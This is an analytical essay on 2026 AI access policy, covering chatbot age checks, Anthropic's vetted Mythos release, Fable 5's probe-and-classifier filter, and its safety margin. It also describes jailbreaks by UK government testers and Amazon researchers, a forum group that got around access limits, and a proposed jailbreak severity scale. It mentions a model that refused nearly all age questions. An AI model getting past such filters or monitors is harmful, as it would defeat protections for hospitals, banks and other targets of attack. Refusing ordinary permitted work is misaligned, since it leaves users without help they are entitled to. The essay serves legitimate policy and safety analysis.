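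A better signal would reduce both kinds of error at once. Roussel (2026) points out in *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?* that behaviour is a limited signal, since a family may share one device and a teenager can imitate an adult. Faces are a more direct signal, and NIST, the US standards agency, tests software that estimates age from them. In 2024 it published results for six programs on about 11.5 million photographs from government records. On visa photographs, the best program's estimates were off by 3.1 years on average, compared with 4.3 years for the best program in 2014. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's.

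An average error of three years is too large to tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, a program that is off by 3.1 years on average would classify about 30% of 16-year-olds as 18 or over. Some shops handle the same problem by asking anyone who looks under 25 for identification. With a cut-off of 25, only about 1% of 16-year-olds would pass without identification, but about 90% of 20-year-olds would have to show it.

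Age is even harder to estimate from voices. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) tested three general-purpose models on recordings of children under 13, because young children tend to talk to AI instead of typing. The models judged the children to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses, depending on the model and the test. Every model that gave answers judged some children aged 5 to 11 to be over 18, and sometimes classified the same recording as under 13 one time and over 18 another. During the research, one provider replaced its model with a successor that refused nearly every question about age, so it no longer worked as an age check. Stewart and colleagues conclude that outsiders should test a company's whole age check, not only the model inside it.

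### Privacy and the sale of Character.AI

OpenAI admitted from the start that asking adults for identification was a "privacy compromise" but considered it worthwhile, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. Persona, which checks the identification, deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. But to estimate age from behaviour, OpenAI also has to analyse what people talk about and when, including people who never appeal the estimate.

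When Character.AI went bankrupt, it planned to auction its users' accounts and chats. Attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, DC, asked the court to protect this data, arguing that the company had promised users it would never sell it (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). Before the auction, Character.AI had lined up a $10 million deal that put no privacy limits on the buyer (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*).

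In early December the company instead chose a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which intends to keep the platform running. The buyer will receive adults' accounts and chat histories but not the accounts or data of users under 18, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court still has to approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

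Excluding minors' data from the sale is a form of age gating, so it has the same weakness. If Character.AI's checks miss 12% of minors, as OpenAI's reportedly did, and the 2.1 million are the minors it has identified, then the company treats nearly 300,000 more minors as adults and would transfer their accounts and chats.

### AB 1064 and the laws that followed

Character.AI and OpenAI chose their own age limits, but California's legislature had tried to impose a stricter one. AB 1064, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering anyone under 18 a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, holding sexual conversations, and putting agreement with the child ahead of accuracy or the child's safety.

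This was close to the argument for refusal, but limited to children. A company that couldn't remove the harm couldn't offer children the product, however much they might gain from it. The standard was also very hard to meet, because almost any chatbot can foreseeably flatter users or be jailbroken at some point. A company could hardly have promised that its model was incapable of these harms.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025, writing that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He also argued that young people need to learn to use AI. His worry about general-purpose chatbots was reasonable. The bill covered only companion chatbots, meaning systems that simulate a lasting human-like relationship, so its supporters could reply that a plain homework tutor would have remained legal. But one sign of such a relationship was remembering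 earlier conversations and using them to personalise later ones, which ChatGPT also does.

On the same day, Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users of any age who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. It must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling minors to engage in sexual conduct. People who are harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

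The extra duties apply only to users whom the company knows to be minors, so a company that never checks ages has fewer duties. Another California law, AB 1043, partly fixes this from January 2027. Whoever sets up a phone or computer will enter the user's age, and the device will pass an age bracket to apps that request it. A company that receives this signal counts as knowing the user's age range. The law doesn't require documentary proof of age, so a child who sets up a device alone can still lie.

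In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which had drafted rival California ballot measures on children and AI, agreed on a joint measure. It called for companies to estimate users' ages and protect those who appeared to be minors. OpenAI was already taking this approach. Nine months later, Common Sense Media's institute rated the result unacceptable.

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act the day before Character.AI announced its ban. As introduced, the bill would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age by more than a typed date of birth. All users would therefore have to give up some privacy, whereas OpenAI asks for proof of age mainly from adults whom its system has mistaken for minors.

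Australia has gone further than California in practice. Since March 2026, industry codes registered by its online safety regulator, eSafety, have required companion chatbots to keep sexual content and material encouraging suicide, self-harm or disordered eating away from children. Services that allow such content must check users' ages, and companies that break the rules risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. Unlike AB 1064, the codes focus on kinds of content. A company can therefore comply without proving that its chatbot could never do harm, but the codes do less to stop a chatbot from making a child dependent on it through innocent conversation.

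### Distress at every age

Age gating makes sense if children are at greater risk than adults or less able to judge the risk for themselves. Both are plausible for a chatbot that imitates a friend. Age is easier to establish than loneliness or a tendency to delusions, and most people already accept age limits on alcohol and gambling. Even a gate that misses 12% of minors may work better than the age labels on lawn darts and magnets, which failed to keep those products away from children.

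But most users in distress are probably adults, because most users are adults. In the example, minors make up one-eighth of users. If they were as likely as adults to be suicidal, a gate that caught 88% of minors would cover only 11% of suicidal users. If they were twice as likely, it would cover about 20%.

The writer Mike Elgan (2026) is harsher in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, arguing that the teenage version proves OpenAI can switch off harmful features and chooses to leave them on for adults. This is a good challenge to premise 2 of the argument for refusal, because a model that can stop implying it has feelings for a 17-year-old can do the same for a 40-year-old. However, some adults want romantic roleplay or a more affectionate manner, and removing it would be a real loss for them. OpenAI also applies some limits to everyone, including that its models should not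 encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users.

A company could compromise by making the stricter version the default for everyone and letting adults turn it off. That would protect adults who never change their settings, and the company would need to check the ages only of users who asked to turn it off. It would do less for a lonely adult who seeks out the warmer version.

A company can also look for distress directly, as OpenAI does with safety context, a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. This could help adults as much as teenagers, but it requires the company to examine some of the most private things people write. Mistakes would also be harder to appeal than when ChatGPT takes an adult for a child, which the adult can correct with a passport, because no document proves that someone is not in distress.

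## Claude Mythos Preview: access for vetted organisations

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at breaking into computers, and published a system card for it. It offered the model only to selected organisations that would use it for defence, and chose them by who they were and what software they looked after. Checking users' ages would not have helped, because a company can't use a person's age to predict whether they will use its model to break into a hospital's computers.

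### Why Anthropic withheld a general release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, as far ahead of the company's earlier models in software engineering, reasoning, knowledge work and help with research. The model could also find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turn them into working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic said it limited access to vetted organisations mainly because criminals could use this ability as easily as defenders.

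Some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for decades. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) admits that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz" but thinks the caution is justified. He cites a test in which Anthropic gave its models known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, turned them into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. In the same test, Mythos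 Preview succeeded 181 times.

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* calls the model's strength in cybersecurity "a direct result" of its general skill with code. This fits premise 2 of the argument for refusal, although it is the developer's explanation and not an experimental result.

Anthropic had a firmer basis for restricting Claude Mythos Preview than OpenAI had for holding back GPT-2. As thezvi points out in *Claude Mythos*, OpenAI acted out of general precaution, without knowing what effects GPT-2 would have. Anthropic could point to specific flaws and to attacks that worked.

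### What Anthropic's own rules required

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risk. Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day that Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets four capability thresholds:

- helping people with basic scientific training to make known chemical or biological weapons
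- helping expert teams to make new weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19
- having the access and skill to carry out serious sabotage, for instance inside an AI company
- greatly speeding up research in fields such as weapons development or AI itself

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not cover cyberattacks by criminals. The system card accordingly states that the decision to limit access to vetted organisations "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic also concluded that the catastrophic risks covered by the policy remained low, and it expected the risk from new chemical and biological weapons to stay low even after a general release. The policy would therefore probably have allowed such a release.

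Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risks of its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless from what it recommends to the whole industry. The company reasoned that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay a dangerous model when it has a clear lead, but only if the model could compress two years of AI progress into one. It concluded that Mythos Preview could not, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

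A minor update to the policy on 2 April, five days before the announcement, made it clearer that Anthropic could still pause development when the policy didn't require it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal blog post about the new version, predicted that some people would be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". The Mythos decision gives them some grounds for concern. Anthropic was more cautious than its rules required, but it could reverse that voluntary decision, and outsiders had no written threshold for cyberattacks to hold it to.

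### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave the chosen organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The 11 launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access.

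The partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, such as searching their own code for flaws or simulating attacks on their systems. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, which anyone may read, reuse and build into other products.

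Anthropic then widened access in steps:

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Mythos Preview, for cybersecurity only |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | The same, once they met security requirements |
| 21 August | Business customers of Anthropic's code-scanning tool | Reports of flaws and suggested repairs from the newer Mythos 5, but not the model itself |
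| 6 October | Security professionals who apply and pass vetting | One of three levels of access to Mythos 5.1 and other models |

*Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose the organisations in the June group because a successful attack on their software could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications.

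In August Anthropic began to offer customers the results of Claude Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can instruct a model directly. A security product can run Mythos 5 in the background and give the customer only a repair or an alert, so the customer cannot ask for a working attack. This is a good way to reach more defenders, but some risk remains because a company's code usually includes open-source parts that others also use. A report of an unrepaired flaw in one of those parts could help a dishonest customer attack other users of that part.

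SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a small group from a private online forum got around the access limits on Mythos Preview the day Anthropic announced it and kept using the model, though not for cybersecurity. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating.

No harm seems to have come of it, but it exposes a weakness in the vetting of organisations, since the people who use the model are their employees and contractors. Suppose 200 organisations each gave 100 people access. If one person in 10,000 were willing to misuse the model, the 20,000 users would include about two such people.

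### What the partners found and fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (rated high or critical in severity). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a new version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks shipped over five times as many fixes as usual in one release. The update does not report how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners fixed in total.

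Records are better for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Many of these projects depend on volunteer maintainers, who have to check each report, write a fix and release it. The table compares the May counts, as The Decoder reproduced them, with Anthropic's latest counts, from November, which also include flaws that other Claude models found.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
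|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates Anthropic sent maintainers about 21 reports a day, and they repaired about three flaws a day. The number of reported flaws without a known repair roughly tripled. Some of those reports may be mistaken, because Anthropic sent more than 3,000 of them without an independent check. Anthropic may also have missed some repairs. Even so, maintainers clearly could not keep up, and several had already asked Anthropic in May to send reports more slowly.

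Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the public records in September for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while maintainers rated only 51.3% as serious. The records were also inconsistent, with 421 repaired flaws listed on one page and 202 on another. Maintainers had fixed at least 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. The headline numbers therefore probably exaggerate the danger Anthropic uncovered, though hundreds of confirmed repairs are still a real benefit.

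The security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling the project "a fantastic PR move" and denying that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, releasing Mythos would have added less risk than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic conceded in May that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws. It has a stronger case that Mythos is better at exploiting them, since the Firefox test showed a large gap. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on computer networks.

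The extra months therefore helped volunteer projects much less than large software makers, which have staff to write repairs and can send them to millions of users. Anthropic's initial support for partners was also mostly free use of a model that finds flaws, when the shortage was of people to check and fix them. In August it announced another $35 million for open-source security, this time partly aimed at repairs, but again as credits for using Claude. Maintainers can use credits to help write repairs, but people still have to review those repairs.

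### Structured access and the vetting schemes of 2026

Glasswing is a form of structured access, which the researcher Toby Shevlane proposed in 2022. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, summarise its advantage as the ability to enforce rules on use, monitor users and withdraw access. Glasswing also restricts who may use the model.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the scheme that replaced Glasswing in October 2026. The scheme's three levels are Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. Anthropic considers what an applicant does, whether it can confirm the applicant's identity, and whether a government or customer might divert the model to other uses. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military,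 intelligence or law enforcement customers.

Members must normally let Anthropic keep records of their use to check for misuse. Some organisations are exempt, which weakens one of the main advantages of structured access. Approved users must also follow security rules, such as logging in with more than a password, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw their access.

OpenAI runs a similar programme for defenders. Anthropic has also extended vetted access beyond cybersecurity, offering *Claude Mythos 5.2* to approved organisations for life sciences research.

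Toh and Jain want regulators or an independent body, rather than developers, to run such tiers. The first tier, for learning, would offer less capable models that anyone could use anonymously. The second, for research and business, would add checks as the models become more capable. In the third, only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, for approved purposes and with full records. A model's tier would depend on its abilities, how independently it acts, the field it is used in, its intended use and its safety record. If these pointed to different tiers, the highest would apply.

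That rule would restrict harmless uses of general-purpose models. Mythos Preview would almost certainly be in the third tier because of its skill at cyberattacks, so a historian would need vetting just to translate letters with it. Restricting individual abilities instead would affect fewer harmless uses. The proposal makes a stronger case for letting an independent body decide who gets access, since that body would not gain sales by admitting a customer.

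### Who is left out, and who chooses

By June, about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the best cyber tools. A small hospital outside the programme still benefits when Microsoft or Mozilla fixes a flaw, as long as it installs the update. It gets no such help with software it wrote itself or a network it set up badly. A joint report by three security organisations, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm organisations in the near term by exploiting flaws faster than defenders could fix them.

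A general release in April would have given the hospital the same tool as the partners, but attackers would have had it too. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while the hospital has to find, test and repair many. Judging by the open-source figures, repairs appear to be slow, so a few months of restricted access probably protected even most of the organisations left out. This argument weakens once criminals can get a similar model elsewhere.

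Another objection is that a private company chose who gained an advantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both launch partners, compete with security firms that were not. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. This does not prove favouritism, since all five look after software that many people rely on. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in the choice, and a rejected firm had no independent body to appeal to.

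Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run such work. So far, though, the US government helps review each new applicant for Specialized Access. This puts a check on the company, but it also means a hospital in another country may depend on the US government for the strongest defensive tools.

The public also lost the model's harmless uses. Partners could use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity, so nobody outside Anthropic could legitimately use it to write a novel or analyse a clinical trial. The loss was limited because people still had Opus 4.6 and its successors, and Anthropic released a comparable model to the public, behind filters, about nine weeks later. But people who needed only a little more ability than Opus 4.6 had went without it for those weeks and got no benefit from the restriction.

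### Internal use while the public waited

Anthropic used the model itself despite refusing a general release. It gave staff an early version six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. An Anthropic risk report describes heavy internal use for coding, producing data and other tasks.

*Beware delaying public deployment* warns about this situation. It names Mythos as a possible example of an unnecessary delay and tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released the model soon after training it. It also recommends that companies release models that can nearly or fully automate AI research to the public before using them for their own research. People would then discover a model's faults in ordinary work before it helped to build its successor.

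The author and Anthropic disagree partly about which harms count. The author argues that Mythos posed no significant risk of a global catastrophe, and Anthropic largely agreed. But Anthropic withheld the model because it could lead to more ordinary harms, such as thefts from banks and attacks on hospitals. It put the current cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year. If easy access to Mythos had raised that by even 2% for a year, it would have added $10 billion in damage.

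The post's argument is also weaker if the model contributes little to AI research. Anthropic didn't think Mythos Preview was speeding up research dramatically, but it was less sure of this than it had been for earlier models. Anthropic also narrowed the gap between what it knew and what the public knew by publishing a system card of more than 240 pages and letting government testers examine the model. Neither step would stop a hidden fault from passing into the next model. For a more capable system, it would be safer to slow internal use as well, as the post recommends.

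The post concedes, in favour of Anthropic's approach, that keeping public models well behind private ones might be the best protection against misuse in the near to medium term, because defenders would always have the better tool. But doing so would be expensive and require discipline, and if the public later got a much stronger model all at once, society might be less prepared than after a series of small steps.

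### A decision about safeguards

In April Anthropic wrote that it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but eventually wanted people to use models of this class widely. For that it needed filters that could detect and block the most dangerous answers. In May it said it hadn't released such a model because no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse.

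Anthropic refused public release mainly because of the safeguards available at the time and the number of flaws still in the world's software. The model's abilities made those safeguards necessary, but Anthropic never argued that the public should be permanently denied those abilities. In refusing, it treated the harm as inseparable inside the model but hoped to separate it with an external filter.

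On 2 June Anthropic repeated that it had yet to develop the "highly robust safeguards" it needed. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same new model, with Fable 5 blocked from high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. The company had not published a measurable standard for judging whether its filters were good enough, so outsiders could not tell whether the filters had met one that week or Anthropic had decided to accept more risk.

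## Claude Fable 5: public release behind filters

In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, with filters for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer limits, went only to vetted users, starting with the members of Project Glasswing. Both versions cost the same, less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

The public gained a lot from this arrangement. According to Anthropic, the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to make a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the model also outscored its rivals from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on every benchmark Anthropic reported.

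### What happens to a blocked request

The cybersecurity filter works in two stages. A simple detector, called a probe, monitors the main model's internal activity during every conversation. If the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model examines it, and the system combines the two verdicts to decide whether to block it. The impossibility proof by Ball and colleagues doesn't cover this design, because it concerns filters that can't examine a model's internal workings. The filter may still be insecure, but building it in the same company as the model has the advantage of making this access possible.

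Anthropic's own apps pass a blocked request to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and notify the user. Developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal and the reason for it, unless they have set up the same fallback.

Opus 4.8 can do harm, but criminals could already use it, so passing requests to it adds little risk. It was also much weaker at cyberattacks. In one test, models tried to build attacks on the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 completed 78% of the measured steps on average and Opus 4.8 completed 40%. Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts when Anthropic ran the test with them on.

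The filters also covered biology, chemistry and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Another filter covered work on building advanced AI models, because Anthropic worried about speeding up rivals with weaker safeguards.

None of these filters addressed harm from how the model talks to people. In Anthropic's tests, the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. The company dealt with most of this by changing the standing instructions its app gives the model.

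### Why Anthropic blocks harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic later published a list of what it wanted the cybersecurity filter to block:

| Kind of request | Examples | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a water supply | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's network to test it, finding flaws that other public models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
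| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing updates, studying malicious software | Allow, apart from some false positives |

The blocked requests in the last two rows make up what Anthropic calls the safety margin. A classifier can't perfectly separate a dangerous request from a harmless one that resembles it, so Anthropic set the classifier to allow only requests that looked very clearly safe. This blocks more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones, just as a strict cut-off in an age check catches more minors but restricts more adults.

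The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A weak jailbreak may get a user slightly past the boundary, but what lies just past it is mostly harmless. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing this would frustrate users.

For people who defend computer systems, the filter removes much of the new model's advantage. Fable 5 may help a hospital's security team repair a known flaw, but Anthropic tries to block it from finding the subtle flaws that other public models miss. Within cybersecurity, premise 2 largely holds for the filter, because it blocks the benefit along with the harm. Outside the filtered subjects, the filter preserves much more of the benefit. A historian can translate letters with the full model without noticing the filter, whereas access to Mythos Preview would have required vetting.

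The filter does little to stop the phishing email in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. It covers phishing that delivers malicious software, but it can't detect from a request for an ordinary-looking email that the email will be used that way.

### How many harmless requests are lost

At launch, Anthropic said that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both harmful and harmless requests. To see what it could mean, suppose that Fable 5 has a million sessions, the filters flag one request in exactly 5% of them, and they catch every harmful request. The number of harmless requests lost then depends on how rare the harmful ones are, which is an assumption here:

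| Assumed share of sessions with a harmful request | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked for each harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 49,000 | 49 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 49,900 | 499 |

Even a filter that catches 499 harmless requests for every harmful one could be worthwhile. Suppose a user loses $2 of benefit when Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5. Stopping one harmful request would then cost other users about $1,000. If only one in a thousand harmful requests would have led to a serious attack, preventing each attack would cost about $1 million. A serious attack on a hospital or a bank can easily cost more than that.

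An average of 5% also doesn't show who bears the loss. Most people rarely ask about viruses or software flaws, but some biologists ask almost entirely about viruses.

### What biologists lost

Anthropic's earlier models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5, Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. It no longer trusted the narrow filter, because models had become better at real laboratory problems and well-funded groups might use these models for very risky research.

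One of Anthropic's tests shows how large both the benefits and harms of release could be. Six biologists with doctorates, three of whom specialised in plant disease, each worked with an AI specialist and Mythos 5 to plan a defence for rice against an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that expert graders estimated would normally take 40 to 95 working days.

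Six teams are too few to establish much, and no comparison group worked without AI. Still, a model that can replace some specialist knowledge in protecting crops could probably do the same for someone designing a pathogen. Anthropic concluded that the model remained below its capability threshold for new biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

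Medical research has just as much to gain. Anthropic's own scientists reported that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster. At launch, the company promised to give a few outside researchers a version without the biology filter.

By August, Anthropic had cut biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), but it still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. If the new filter was about as safe as the old one, most of the original loss came from a crude filter rather than from harm that could not be isolated. That would fit the experiments on removing dangerous biology from models. Alternatively, Anthropic may have accepted more risk in return for fewer complaints.

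### Three days on sale, then a suspension

Anthropic did not expect the filters to be perfect. It most feared a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one in a programme that paid for discoveries, and found none. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by Ben Hayum of the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute made a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic described this as progress towards a universal jailbreak. It released the model anyway, reasoning that it only had to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could detect them before criminals could use them widely.

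Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June. Within days, US officials learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was an export control, a rule that restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Hayum describes it as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

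The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned other developers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that they might now need a way to check their users' nationality.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that many weaker models could find the same flaws. All eight models the company tested could also produce the same demonstration of an attack. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model, and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company.

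The government let some US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during coding and debugging.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the change did little to make anyone safer, because the technique it blocked gave attackers nothing new. It also took some useful help away from programmers. Accepting that loss may have been reasonable in order to get the model back.

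A 99% block rate also protects less than it seems to, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would get through at least once about 63% of the time. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also keeps records of all use of these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

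### Whether the government overreacted

The government had some reason to worry. It considered its source a "highly credible trusted partner", and a method that unlocks a minor ability may also unlock a dangerous one. According to Hayum, the order came after Anthropic failed to fix the jailbreak immediately and disable access to the model.

Anthropic at first called the discovery "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and complained that it had received only "verbal evidence". It later argued that the technique had bypassed the filter only within its safety margin, where it blocks routine defensive work as a precaution. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it reported that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, had examined both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong".

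Writing on 26 June, Hayum criticised the government for having no settled process for determining how serious the jailbreak was. Its seriousness was still in dispute, and he took neither side. He wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models and recommend a response in proportion to the danger.

Such a process might have settled the matter much sooner, because comparing Fable 5 with weaker models was an obvious early test. A short suspension is easy to defend while experts check how far a bypass reaches, but this one lasted almost three weeks. The suspension also stopped vetted defenders from using Mythos 5.

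Nationality was also a poor way to decide who could use the model, because under the order an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a French hospital could not. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law, according to a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

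### A scale for judging jailbreaks

After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its early version scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can get the same help from existing tools | The model does expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on only one flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
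| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | The technique is already public |

The sum of the scores gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level if the sum seems to understate the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and the jailbreak gets level 0, however easy it is to find or use.

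Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would get level 0 today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

By this standard, the technique in the Amazon report would probably also get level 0, since weaker models could do the same things. That result favors Anthropic, which proposed the scale after the dispute. But Hayum had independently suggested four similar criteria a few days earlier, which also treated help that people can get elsewhere as less serious. One of his criteria was whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. This is a useful addition because a real cyberattack usually takes many steps.

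Measuring capability gain against existing tools has the same weakness as measuring the marginal risk of open weights, because the baseline rises with each new public model. A scale for jailbreaks therefore also needs a limit on absolute risk.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with CVSS, a scale that security teams have used for two decades to rate software flaws. CVSS gives teams a common language, but a high rating doesn't show that criminals are likely to exploit a flaw, so many teams combine it with other measures. A jailbreak score would have similar limits. A company and a government could use it to agree that a jailbreak was at level 2, but they would still have to decide whether level 2 justified a new filter or a suspension.

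Anthropic specified a response only for the most severe class of jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are already using to cripple power grids or banks. It would start work on countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity. Hayum listed possible responses, from repairing the filter to cutting off public access, but did not set a threshold for each. The proposals made jailbreaks easier to compare but did not settle how much dangerous help a public model's filters may let through.

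### Fable 5.2 and the pause on new releases

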